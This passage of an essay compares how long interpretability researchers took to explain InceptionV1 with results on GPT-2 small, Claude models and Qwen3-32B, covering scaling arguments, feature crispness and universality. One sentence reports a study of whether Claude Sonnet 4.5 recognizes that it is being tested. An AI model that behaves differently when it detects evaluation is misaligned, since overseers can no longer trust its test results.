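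In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that automation was "not my favorite option", though he called it "a good fallback". His objection was partly a matter of taste, because he liked the idea of humans understanding things. He also said that many proposals combined immature ideas from AI alignment with immature ideas about circuits, which gives a plan more places to fail. Daniel Filan doubted the alternative. Reviewing evhub's essay about a year after it appeared, he noted that the circuits work involved inspecting weights and neurons by hand and said he didn't expect that to scale.

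Filan has turned out to be right about naming features. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model, and used an AI system to work out what they mean. At five minutes each, labelling them by hand would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,400 person-years, which is more labour than any interpretability team has ever had. At the same rate, InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would take one person 833 hours, less than half a working year.

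Explaining computations was further behind. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that his company had found only a small number of circuits by hand and was still trying to automate the search. He expected a model to contain millions of them. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, and programming was a good part of the curve study, from drawing the test images to building displays of weights. An AI agent could probably run most of the team's tests on every neuron in InceptionV1 for a modest sum. It is harder to hand over the choice of a new test when a neuron does something unexpected, as when 4a:406 turned out to respond to the rims of cups.

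Amodei gives no error rate for the automatic labels, and their usefulness depends on it. Mistakes compound along connections, just as gaps in coverage do. If 90% of labels are right and errors are independent, a chain of five neurons has all its labels correct 59% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the figure drops to 17%. A wrong label also does more harm than a missing one, since nobody knows to check it.

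The circuits team had seen this happen with Net Dissect, the automatic method that labeled a whisker detector as a cat detector. In mixed3b, it matched many neurons that looked like curve or boundary detectors to other concepts, often whole objects that such an early layer could hardly recognize. The matches were weak, so a careful user would have distrusted them. Net Dissect could only choose from a fixed list of concepts. Modern language models write much more flexible descriptions, but a fluent description is easier to believe when it is wrong.

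Automation therefore moves much of the work from writing explanations to checking them. Programs can do part of the checking too. They can run tests such as the one with drawn curves, or swap a rebuilt circuit into the network and measure the loss of accuracy, which is close to the standard Goh proposed.

A network could pass that test without anyone having read the explanation. Whether the lag would then be over depends on whose understanding counts, so Olah's preference for human understanding, which he described as aesthetic, would decide the end date. If a machine's verified account is enough, the remaining work on InceptionV1 might take months, but if people have to understand the account themselves, they would still have to read something as long as the source code of an operating system.

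## The argument from InceptionV1 to language models

One could use InceptionV1's six years to argue that language models will take longer to understand, or that they will take less time. The pessimistic argument goes:

1. Researchers needed about six years to explain part of InceptionV1, which has only 6.8 million parameters.
2. Language models are thousands of times larger.
3. What researchers learn about one network does little to shorten the work on the next.
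4. Therefore language models will take longer than InceptionV1 to reach the same level of understanding.

The optimistic argument starts from the same history:

1. For most of the six years, researchers were either not studying the network's weights or still inventing the tools to do so.
2. The tools now exist, and so does a field of people who use them.
3. Therefore language models will reach that level sooner.

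Both are reconstructed from claims that people made separately. Rob Wiblin raised the point about size when he interviewed Olah for 80,000 Hours, and Olah called it "a very reasonable concern" and the main downside of circuits. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues considered the possibility that lessons don't carry over between networks, but they suspected that they do. Olah was optimistic about large models in 2021, though he based this on ways of handling their size and not on what had happened in the six years after InceptionV1's release.

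The premises about size and about waiting don't contradict each other. The lag is roughly

years before the work starts + amount of work ÷ (number of people × speed of each).

The optimistic argument is about how soon the work starts and how fast it goes, while the premise about size is about how much work there is. *Curve Circuits* came out 6.4 years after the 2014 paper, with 3.8 years passing before Olah began on the weights and 2.6 years after. If researchers start on a language model the day it comes out, the work can take about 2.5 times as long as those 2.6 years before the total exceeds 6.4 years. So the optimistic premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, if the amount of work grows much faster than the workforce and its speed.

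### A factor of two million

Olah compared the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood, which had 50,000 parameters, to the largest language models of 2021, which had hundreds of billions. Even a model with 100 billion parameters is two million times as large as that circuit.

That number combines two gaps. InceptionV1 has 136 times as many parameters as the curve circuit, and a language model with 100 billion parameters has about 14,700 times as many as InceptionV1. The first gap exists because the team hadn't explained the rest of InceptionV1 to this standard, and only the second comes from language models being larger.

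The 14,700-fold difference in size may not matter to someone who wants to explain one circuit of 50,000 parameters well. But explaining the same share of the model as the curve circuit is of InceptionV1, about 0.7%, would mean explaining 14,700 times as many parameters. To keep the lag at 6.4 years, even if work began as soon as the model was released, the number of people times their speed would have to grow about 6,000-fold.

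One of Olah's replies was that circuits contain motifs, a term he borrowed from systems biology for patterns that recur across a network. He said that one motif, the union, in which a neuron combines two cases such as left-facing and right-facing dogs, doesn't save researchers much work. But rotational symmetry reduced the work about 50-fold in the curve circuit, and Olah took this as a sign that bridging several orders of magnitude was "not completely a fool's errand".

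Dividing two million by 50 gives 40,000, which looks like a good start. But the team had already used the 50-fold saving to explain the 50,000 parameters, which amounted to only about 1,000 distinct ones. A fair comparison counts distinct parameters on both sides:

| Saving from repetition in the language model | Distinct parameters to explain | Ratio to the curve circuit's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 billion | 100 million |
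| 50-fold | 2 billion | 2 million |
| 2,500-fold | 40 million | 40,000 |

A language model with as much repetition as the curve circuit would therefore leave the gap unchanged. There is also some reason to expect less repetition, because the figure of 50 depends on curves in photographs pointing in any direction, and sentences don't rotate. Even in InceptionV1, rotated copies are common mainly in the early layers. Language models may well have symmetries of their own, but the curve circuit can't be used to estimate how much work those would save.

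Olah also suggested using more people, and Wiblin asked why he would stop at 1,000 instead of using 10,000 or 100,000. If the curve circuit took six person-months, two million pieces of the same size would take a million person-years. That is 1,000 years for 1,000 people, or ten years for 100,000. The estimate assumes that effort rises in proportion to parameters and that the average piece is as hard to understand as the curve circuit, and nobody has tested either assumption.

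Olah said scaling up the existing circuits approach wasn't his top bet. He hoped researchers would also find larger structures, comparable to tissues in biology, and use them to decide where to look closely. A doctor who knows the problem is in the heart doesn't need to examine the foot. Likewise, researchers worried about manipulation could look for the part of a language model that handles social reasoning and study only that. If that part made up a thousandth of the model, the factor of two million would fall to 2,000.

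This would save more work than any of the other replies, but it gives up on explaining the whole model and requires showing that the rest can safely be ignored. *Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay from January 2021, points out that many small weights connect any group of neurons to others that seem irrelevant, and that a network may store the same ability in a second place. One experiment it proposes is deleting InceptionV1's black-and-white circuit and testing how well the network then learns to separate black-and-white photographs from colour ones. If it still learned easily, the deleted circuit would not have accounted for all of the network's ability to tell them apart.

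### Crisper features in stronger networks

Olah also expected features to become crisper as networks improve. He argued that a weak network lacks the capacity to represent the right concepts and represents confused ones instead. For example, he considered InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. In 2019, evhub described Olah's view as a curve in which very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat larger ones are hard to interpret, and interpretability then improves until models reach roughly human-level performance. Beyond that point, in this view, models' concepts stay crisp but become alien to people.

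This reply is easier to test than the others, at least in vision. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared GoogLeNet with eight newer networks. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. The study reused the test from Borowski and colleagues, in which participants choose which of two new photographs excites a neuron more, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Thirty people judged each of 84 randomly chosen neurons per network, using as references nine photographs that strongly excited the neuron and nine that excited it least.

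All nine networks scored about 80% when the references were photographs. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, did slightly worse. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. When the references were feature visualizations instead, the more accurate networks tended to score lower.

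The 80% score also overstates how well the neurons were understood, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range of responses. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, using slightly less extreme photographs from the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations they fell almost to chance.

The comparison may have favoured GoogLeNet a little. Researchers had developed feature visualization mainly on that network, so Zimmermann and his co-authors had to adjust its settings for each of the others. They also drew GoogLeNet's neurons only from the last layers of its modules, which left out the bottlenecks, where neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. In most of the other networks, they sampled the convolutional layers more broadly.

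Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a more serious flaw. They reran the test on two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range, which should give participants almost no useful information. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because they could rule out the photograph that looked like the weakly exciting references. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, so their gains over the new baselines are 23 and about 26 points, which reverses their order.

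A difference of a few points between networks, such as GoogLeNet's small lead over the newest designs, therefore means little. The flaw is less likely to hide a large improvement. Before the study, Zimmermann and his co-authors set ten points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and the two baselines differ by only about six.

A larger follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It replaced the participants with a program that compares images, and tested more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. The better a network classified images, the less interpretable its neurons were on average. An earlier version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), also tracked one ResNet-50 through training. Interpretability rose steeply during the first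 pass through the data, then fell steadily over the remaining 99 while accuracy improved. However, the program solves the same two-photograph task as the participants did, so it may share the flaw that Colin and colleagues found.

Some evidence does support Olah. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automatic measures of clarity, checked against people's judgements, and finds that smaller and weaker convolutional networks are usually less interpretable. But it finds that vision transformers, which are generally newer, are also usually less interpretable.

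Colin and colleagues then ran an experiment that used neither single neurons nor the two-photograph choice. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, and asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four general-purpose models of about the same size, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80. In a separate test, participants wrote descriptions of the features and were most confident about those from DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

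A smaller transformer trained on labels scored 80, below the larger one's 86, so size alone didn't seem to be the problem. The scores didn't correlate significantly with accuracy, though with six networks only a very strong correlation would have been significant. Scores were higher for models whose features respond to small, well-defined parts of an image. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages such features, was among the easier general-purpose models to interpret.

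In vision, then, features don't seem to have become much crisper since 2014. Olah's curve could still be right if the peak came early, but a curve that rises and then falls can fit almost any result unless someone says in advance where the peak is. These results are also hard to extend to language models. The experiments test whether people can recognize what a feature responds to, which is easier than explaining how the network computes it. The largest network in the 2023 comparison was about a thousandth the size of the language models Olah was discussing.

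### Features that recur in other networks

If researchers had to start again with every network, the pessimistic argument would be nearly as strong without its premise about size. But Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in three other well-known image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and some of the same early features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal", and a better test is whether other networks also build a feature the same way.

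The team came closest to such a test with InceptionV1's fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail next to a smooth area, such as a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background. Nobody on the team had expected such a feature. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the network builds all fifteen from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones.

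Here is a simplified version. Let F be the response to fine texture and S the response to smooth texture, each on the left or right of a patch. A detector for fine detail on the left computes

max(0, F(left) − F(right) + S(right) − S(left)).

If the feathers on the left give F(left) = 4, the blur on the right gives S(right) = 4, and the other two responses are 0, the output is 8. Feathers on both sides give 0, and so does blur on both sides. The mirror image gives −8, which the ReLU turns into 0.

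The next layer uses the result mainly to find the edges of objects, often regardless of which side is blurred. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

The team found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, in each case between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. It then analysed the weights behind the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and found the same two components in all three, with nearly opposite weights. This is much better evidence than matching pictures, because the detectors are also built the same way. But it concerns one simple family of detectors in the early layers, and the researchers identified the components partly from feature visualizations.

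Brains are a more distant comparison. Olah and colleagues wrote that if biologists found a previously unknown feature in the brain after it was predicted from an artificial network, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate for such a feature.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe neurons in mice that look rather similar. Each neuron responds to a small region of what the mouse sees. It responds most strongly when one part of that region contains a fine texture, whatever its exact position, and the other part contains a particular smoother pattern. The boundary between the two parts tends to fall at the edge of an object.

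To find these neurons, Ding and colleagues recorded how mice responded to 5,100 photographs and trained a network overnight to predict the responses. They used the network to design sets of very different images that should all excite the same neuron, and showed them to the mice the next day. On average, the images produced 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, fairly close to the 85% the network had predicted.

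The mouse neurons resemble InceptionV1's detectors but prefer a specific pattern on the smooth side, whereas InceptionV1's detectors accept smooth areas in general. Still, the result makes it less likely that high-low frequency detectors are a quirk of a few image classifiers. It is evidence for universality in vision, where animals and networks both have to separate objects from backgrounds, but it doesn't show whether two language models will share features.

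### CLIP, two months after its announcement

CLIP, the OpenAI network that matches images with captions, was a harder test because it was trained so differently. Olah told 80,000 Hours that its early layers contained many features the team knew from other vision models, but its last layers were unlike anything they had seen. One late neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to alarm clocks and pancakes, so it seems to represent the morning.

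Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with InceptionV1 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. CLIP has a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to drawings of him and to the word "spider". The InceptionV1 neuron they compared it with detects people in general, and responds to faces but not much to drawings of faces. A complete catalogue of InceptionV1's late neurons would therefore have been little help in understanding CLIP's.

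The methods helped a great deal. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* (March 2021) reported that researchers could readily interpret most neurons in one version of CLIP using feature visualizations and strongly activating photographs. Some of the neuron descriptions also predicted CLIP's mistakes. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making that neuron fire.

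All this appeared two months after the company announced CLIP, whereas researchers took 3.1 years to publish pictures for neurons in every module of InceptionV1. This large reduction is probably the best evidence for the optimistic argument, but the team worked at the company that built CLIP and presumably had access to it before the announcement. The version they studied was also an enlarged ResNet-50, a convolutional network like the ones their tools were made for.

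In those two months, the researchers described neurons but did not explain any circuit as thoroughly as the curve detectors had been explained. The descriptions were also incomplete. CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. They suspected that CLIP stores the information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

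### What reached transformers

Today's large language models are transformers, a different design from both InceptionV1 and the version of CLIP that the team studied. *Transparency and AGI safety* warned in 2021 that different designs might need different theories, even if their workings turned out to be similar at a high level.

The basic concepts have carried over to language models, where researchers still look for features that correspond to directions and for circuits that connect them. A fairly specific idea from CLIP, the multimodal neuron, also proved useful. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*, Schwettmann (2023) reported similar neurons in transformers that had first learned from text alone. The standards of proof don't depend on images either, since a researcher can remove part of a transformer and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

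Superposition also occurs in language models. Researchers who had seen polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 knew what to look for, but they still had to separate the meanings combined in each neuron.

The catalogue of visual neurons, with its fur textures and curve orientations, is no use for a model that takes in only text, and the rotational symmetry that made the curve circuit manageable has no obvious counterpart there. Feature visualization transferred poorly even to other vision models. When Zimmermann and his co-authors applied the usual method to vision transformers in 2023, they got no coherent images, so they left those networks out of the feature visualization half of the experiment. Colin and colleagues later used a newer method. Text is harder still, because an optimizer can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel.

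The pessimistic premise about carry-over is therefore about half right. Researchers only need to develop concepts and general methods once, and these shorten the lag and make each person faster. But they have to make a new catalogue for each new kind of network, and the work grows with the network's size.

### One network, chosen when it was already old

If we knew nothing about how language models differ from InceptionV1 and treated the two lags as random draws from the same distribution, the lag for language models would be as likely to be longer than InceptionV1's six years as shorter. We also can't estimate how far apart the two lags are likely to be, because one observation gives no estimate of the spread. Any forecast other than 50:50 about which lag is longer has to come from the premises about size, tools and carry-over.

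The six-year lag also depends heavily on how old the network was when the team started. The team worked on the weights from mid-2018 to January 2021. With the same effort and success, the lag would have been about eight years for AlexNet and 2.6 years for a network published in mid-2018.

InceptionV1 was probably also a favourable choice because researchers had refined feature visualization on it for years, and Olah already thought it more interpretable than AlexNet. People tend to keep working on networks where their tools give good results, so the team's success may overstate how well the same methods would have worked on a randomly chosen network. Choosing an old network lengthened the lag, though its convenience probably reduced the time the work took. Nobody knows by how much, so it isn't possible to correct for both effects.

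CLIP adds a second case, but the same team studied it with the same tools and in less depth. To estimate a typical lag, one would need perhaps a dozen networks, with the date when somebody first explained each to the same standard. The sample would also have to include networks that people gave up trying to explain, and researchers seldom publish those attempts.

Many researchers doubted that anyone could understand a neural network's internals at all, and Olah told Wiblin that he studied circuits partly to show that it was possible. One well-explained circuit is enough to show this, regardless of how the team chose the network or how long the work took.

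## The same measurement applied to language models

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in February 2019, and 3.7 years passed before researchers published a detailed trace of one of its behaviours. Substantial results on the internals of two of Anthropic's Claude models came out within six months of their release. Nobody has explained any of these models completely. The intervals are hard to compare because cataloguing features, tracing one behaviour, rewriting a part by hand and explaining a whole model are different achievements.

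### GPT-2 small and the remaining name

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which works on one token at a time.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model finishes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of such cases. The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They replaced what one head sends to a later part of the network with what it would send for a sentence with unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads,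 most of which do one of three jobs:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and pass on its earlier position.
2. At the end of the sentence, others use this information to steer the next group away from "John".
3. The last group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

On average, the score for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than the score for "John", which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely (e^3.56). When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the difference was still about 3.10, or 87% of the original. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the researchers give the circuit's size as 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

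The 87% figure measures how closely the 26 heads matched the full model's score difference, not how much of the behaviour they explained. A simpler circuit matched it more closely, to within 0.1, yet clearly lacked parts that the model uses. When the researchers removed all the heads that normally copy the name, others took over and the difference fell by only 5%. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a targeted search still found sets of heads whose removal left the score differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 points apart.

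They also left the MLPs running throughout and didn't explain them, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

The explanation did predict a weakness. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%, though Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit. Questions about the task remained open in May 2026, when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* studied the prompts that the model gets wrong.

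### Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024. On 21 May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported the training of sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Many of these features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, and to both abstract discussions and concrete examples of it. The researchers could also use the features to change the model's behaviour. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge.

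The autoencoders reproduced at least 65% of the variance in that one layer's activity. To see how many concepts were missing, the researchers looked for a feature for each London borough. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs, but only about 60% had a feature in the largest dictionary. The study is closer to the catalogue of early vision than to the curve circuit, because it mostly describes what features respond to and what happens when they change, not how earlier layers compute them.

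Anyone repeating the measurement should use the original publication date. Templeton and colleagues posted the paper again in May 2026, and using that date would lengthen the interval from 2.6 months to 2.2 years.

### Attribution graphs and Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how features combine to produce an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic released the model in October 2024 and the paper was published on 27 March 2025. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out "Texas" first or memorized the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

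An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead to one answer on one prompt. Researchers build it as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features that people can usually name. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding what they receive. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had 30 million features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, call the resulting network a replacement model.
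2. They run the prompt through both networks and add back whatever the substitute got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy over the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each head reads from.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. As with the curve detectors, a contribution is a weight multiplied by a response. Features become the dots of the graph, and contributions become its arrows.
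4. They delete the dots and arrows that matter little, and a person merges similar features, such as several about Texas, into one group.
5. They test the graph on the original model by suppressing a group and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

In an invented example, the "say Austin" group receives 5 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", 1 directly from "Dallas" and 3 from error nodes. Named features account for 9 of the total 12, or 75%. The graph also predicts that setting the "Texas" group to zero will reduce the total to 7. If the total hardly changes in the original model, the graph is wrong about that step.

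Lindsey and colleagues found that the model goes through "Texas" to get from Dallas to Austin, and also uses a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

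The researchers also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features changed the last word of that second line. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their published successes, which they call a biased sample, capture "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". Because the graphs copy the attention patterns from the original model, they don't explain why it attends to one word rather than another. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, explained attention heads but left out the MLPs.

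Making the graphs is also slow. Anthropic said even a short prompt takes a few hours. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about 1.7 years of full-time work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the grouping step by giving a language model descriptions of the features. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, their program found a group for the intermediate state in 97. They also used it to annotate 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text, and a second model picked out those worth a person's time.

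### A small model's layers taken apart

Each attribution graph explains a model's behavior on one prompt, and it isn't clear how to combine many graphs into an explanation of the whole model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) presents a method whose results should combine. It splits the model's weights into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in a layer's activity and writes another.

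For instance, suppose piece A turns an input (x, y) into (2x, 0) and piece B turns it into (y, y). Their sum is (2x + y, y). For the input (3, 0), piece B outputs (0, 0), so a researcher can remove it without changing the result. For (0, 3), the researcher can remove piece A instead.

The method searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one token. Researchers must be able to remove the others in any combination without harm. If two pieces contribute +5 and −5, removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, so the method must count both as needed. During training, an automatic adversary looks for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

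Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. They left out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters, or 42% of the total. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

The model's prediction error, on a scale where lower is better, shows how much the pieces capture:

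| What remains of the model | Prediction error | Share of training after which the original did as well |
|---|---|---|
| original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| all the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| needed pieces, with the others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| needed pieces only, under several definitions of "needed" | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

With only the needed pieces, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. Its error still looks close to the fully trained original's because a model makes most of its progress early in training. The adversary did moderate damage after searching for 20 steps, but after 320 steps it found supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changed the predictions drastically.

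The researchers then edited the model by hand. They found a piece that is active when the model is completing an emoticon, such as after a colon, and changed its output so that the model predicted an "o" for the mouth. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose an easy case.

This is the closest any of these language-model studies comes to the handwritten curve circuit, though it isn't very close. The curve researchers wrote their own weights into an empty network, while Bushnaq and colleagues redirected the output of a component that training had already produced.

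Bushnaq and colleagues took apart the weights of all four of the model's layers, but they write that they have not yet explained how the pieces together compute an output. They studied only a few behaviours, including how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her". They trained the model themselves for this study, so it has no lag between release and understanding.

### Back to single neurons

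In October 2026, Cammarata, a member of the original circuits team, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this machinery may be unnecessary. The paper reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model Alibaba released in April 2025. Neurons in such models can respond positively or negatively, and he calls each sign a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, leaving 2–4% that nobody understands yet. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

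Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. For example, one tool had made a neuron for the *Titanic* appear to have unrelated functions as well. Many of these were responses to text where the word "boat" was about to appear, which the tool did not detect because it analyzed only earlier text.

His essay also reinterprets a circuit that he and Olah had found in InceptionV1, in which a car detector spreads into dog neurons. This was the original example of superposition, but he now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from them. He argues that faults in the architecture made InceptionV1's late layers messy, and that weak tools made them look worse. He trained a modified version of the same size on the same data, and says that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this version the first non-trivial network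 that he feels he mostly understands.

If he is right, part of the lag for InceptionV1 came from that design and not from a general property of neural networks. But the modified version has different weights from the 2014 network, so understanding it doesn't end the lag for the original. "Mostly understand" is also one expert's impression of his own progress, like Olah's 2020 estimate of 3,000 neurons.

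Other results from November 2026 partly support him. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

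*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needs few of its neurons at a time. The model uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token, and keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in those blocks raised its prediction error by 2.9%.

This figure comes from a single model, as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* after testing 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, so a single prediction would take much more work to explain in the larger model. Only the companies that built models with unpublished designs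 can check whether any of this applies to them, a limitation that testingthewaters (2026) also noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. Even if only 3% of the poles are not understood, that is roughly 100,000, ten times the number of neurons in InceptionV1.

### Years, then months

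| Model | Released | Study | Interval | Level reached | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | Wang and colleagues, November 2022 | 3.7 years | one behaviour traced | 87% of a score difference on one task |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | 2.6 months | features catalogued | at least 65% of the variance in one layer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025 | 5 months | behaviours traced on single prompts | insight for about a quarter of prompts |
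| 67-million-parameter model | trained for the study | Bushnaq and colleagues, April 2026 | none | weights divided, a few behaviours traced, one piece edited by hand | 8–27% of training recovered |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | Cammarata, October 2026 | 18 months | neurons described in a preliminary audit | all but 2–4% of poles |

The time from a model's release to a first partial result fell for similar kinds of results. Researchers published pictures for neurons in every module of InceptionV1 after 3.1 years and a catalogue of features for Claude 3 Sonnet after 2.6 months. They traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small after 3.7 years and several behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku after five months.

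The interval hasn't fallen steadily, though. Qwen3-32B is newer than both Claude models and its weights have been public since its release, but the audit came 18 months later. This suggests that the interval depends a good deal on when a capable team decides to study the model.

No model has reached the last level. By 5 December 2026, GPT-2 small had gone 7.8 years without a full explanation, Claude 3 Sonnet 2.8 years and Claude 3.5 Haiku 2.1 years. As with InceptionV1, these lower bounds partly reflect what researchers choose to work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could make measurable progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, whose main aim had been to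 understand models fully, now gave more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Reasons the intervals look short

The two shortest intervals come from a company studying its own models. Anthropic's researchers could inspect Claude 3 Sonnet before its release, so they may have had considerably more than 2.6 months. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, discusses a study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic included that study in the report it issued with the model in September 2025, so the lag is zero. For outside researchers, the interval has not begun, because Anthropic has never released the weights of these models.

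The intervals also leave out the time spent inventing tools. Eight months before their paper, and five months before Claude 3 Sonnet came out, Templeton and colleagues had shown that sparse autoencoders work on a much smaller language model. If one treats language models as one kind of network and counts from GPT-2's release, the first catalogue of features from a commercial model took 5.3 years, close to the 5.5 years between InceptionV1 and *Zoom In*.

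A shorter interval doesn't have to mean less labour. *Zoom In* has six authors, and the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku has 27. If all 27 had worked on it full-time from the model's release to publication, they would have spent over 11 person-years, about twice the rough estimate for the whole circuits project. The true figure is surely lower, since many of them had other work.

Recent models also look quicker to explain than they are, because the slow cases among them are still missing from the table. Suppose every model, whatever its release date, is equally likely to take one, two, three or four years to yield a first result. The average would be 2.5 years, but in December 2026 the only models from late 2025 with a result would be those that took one year.

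The standards of proof also differ from those of the curve work. Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs causally by intervening in the original model, but each graph covers one prompt. Wang and colleagues were stricter than the curve researchers in one respect, since they measured how much their circuit left out and published the tests it failed. None of the language-model studies in the table includes a handmade copy of a circuit, as the curve work did, so by that standard the interval has not ended for any of these models.

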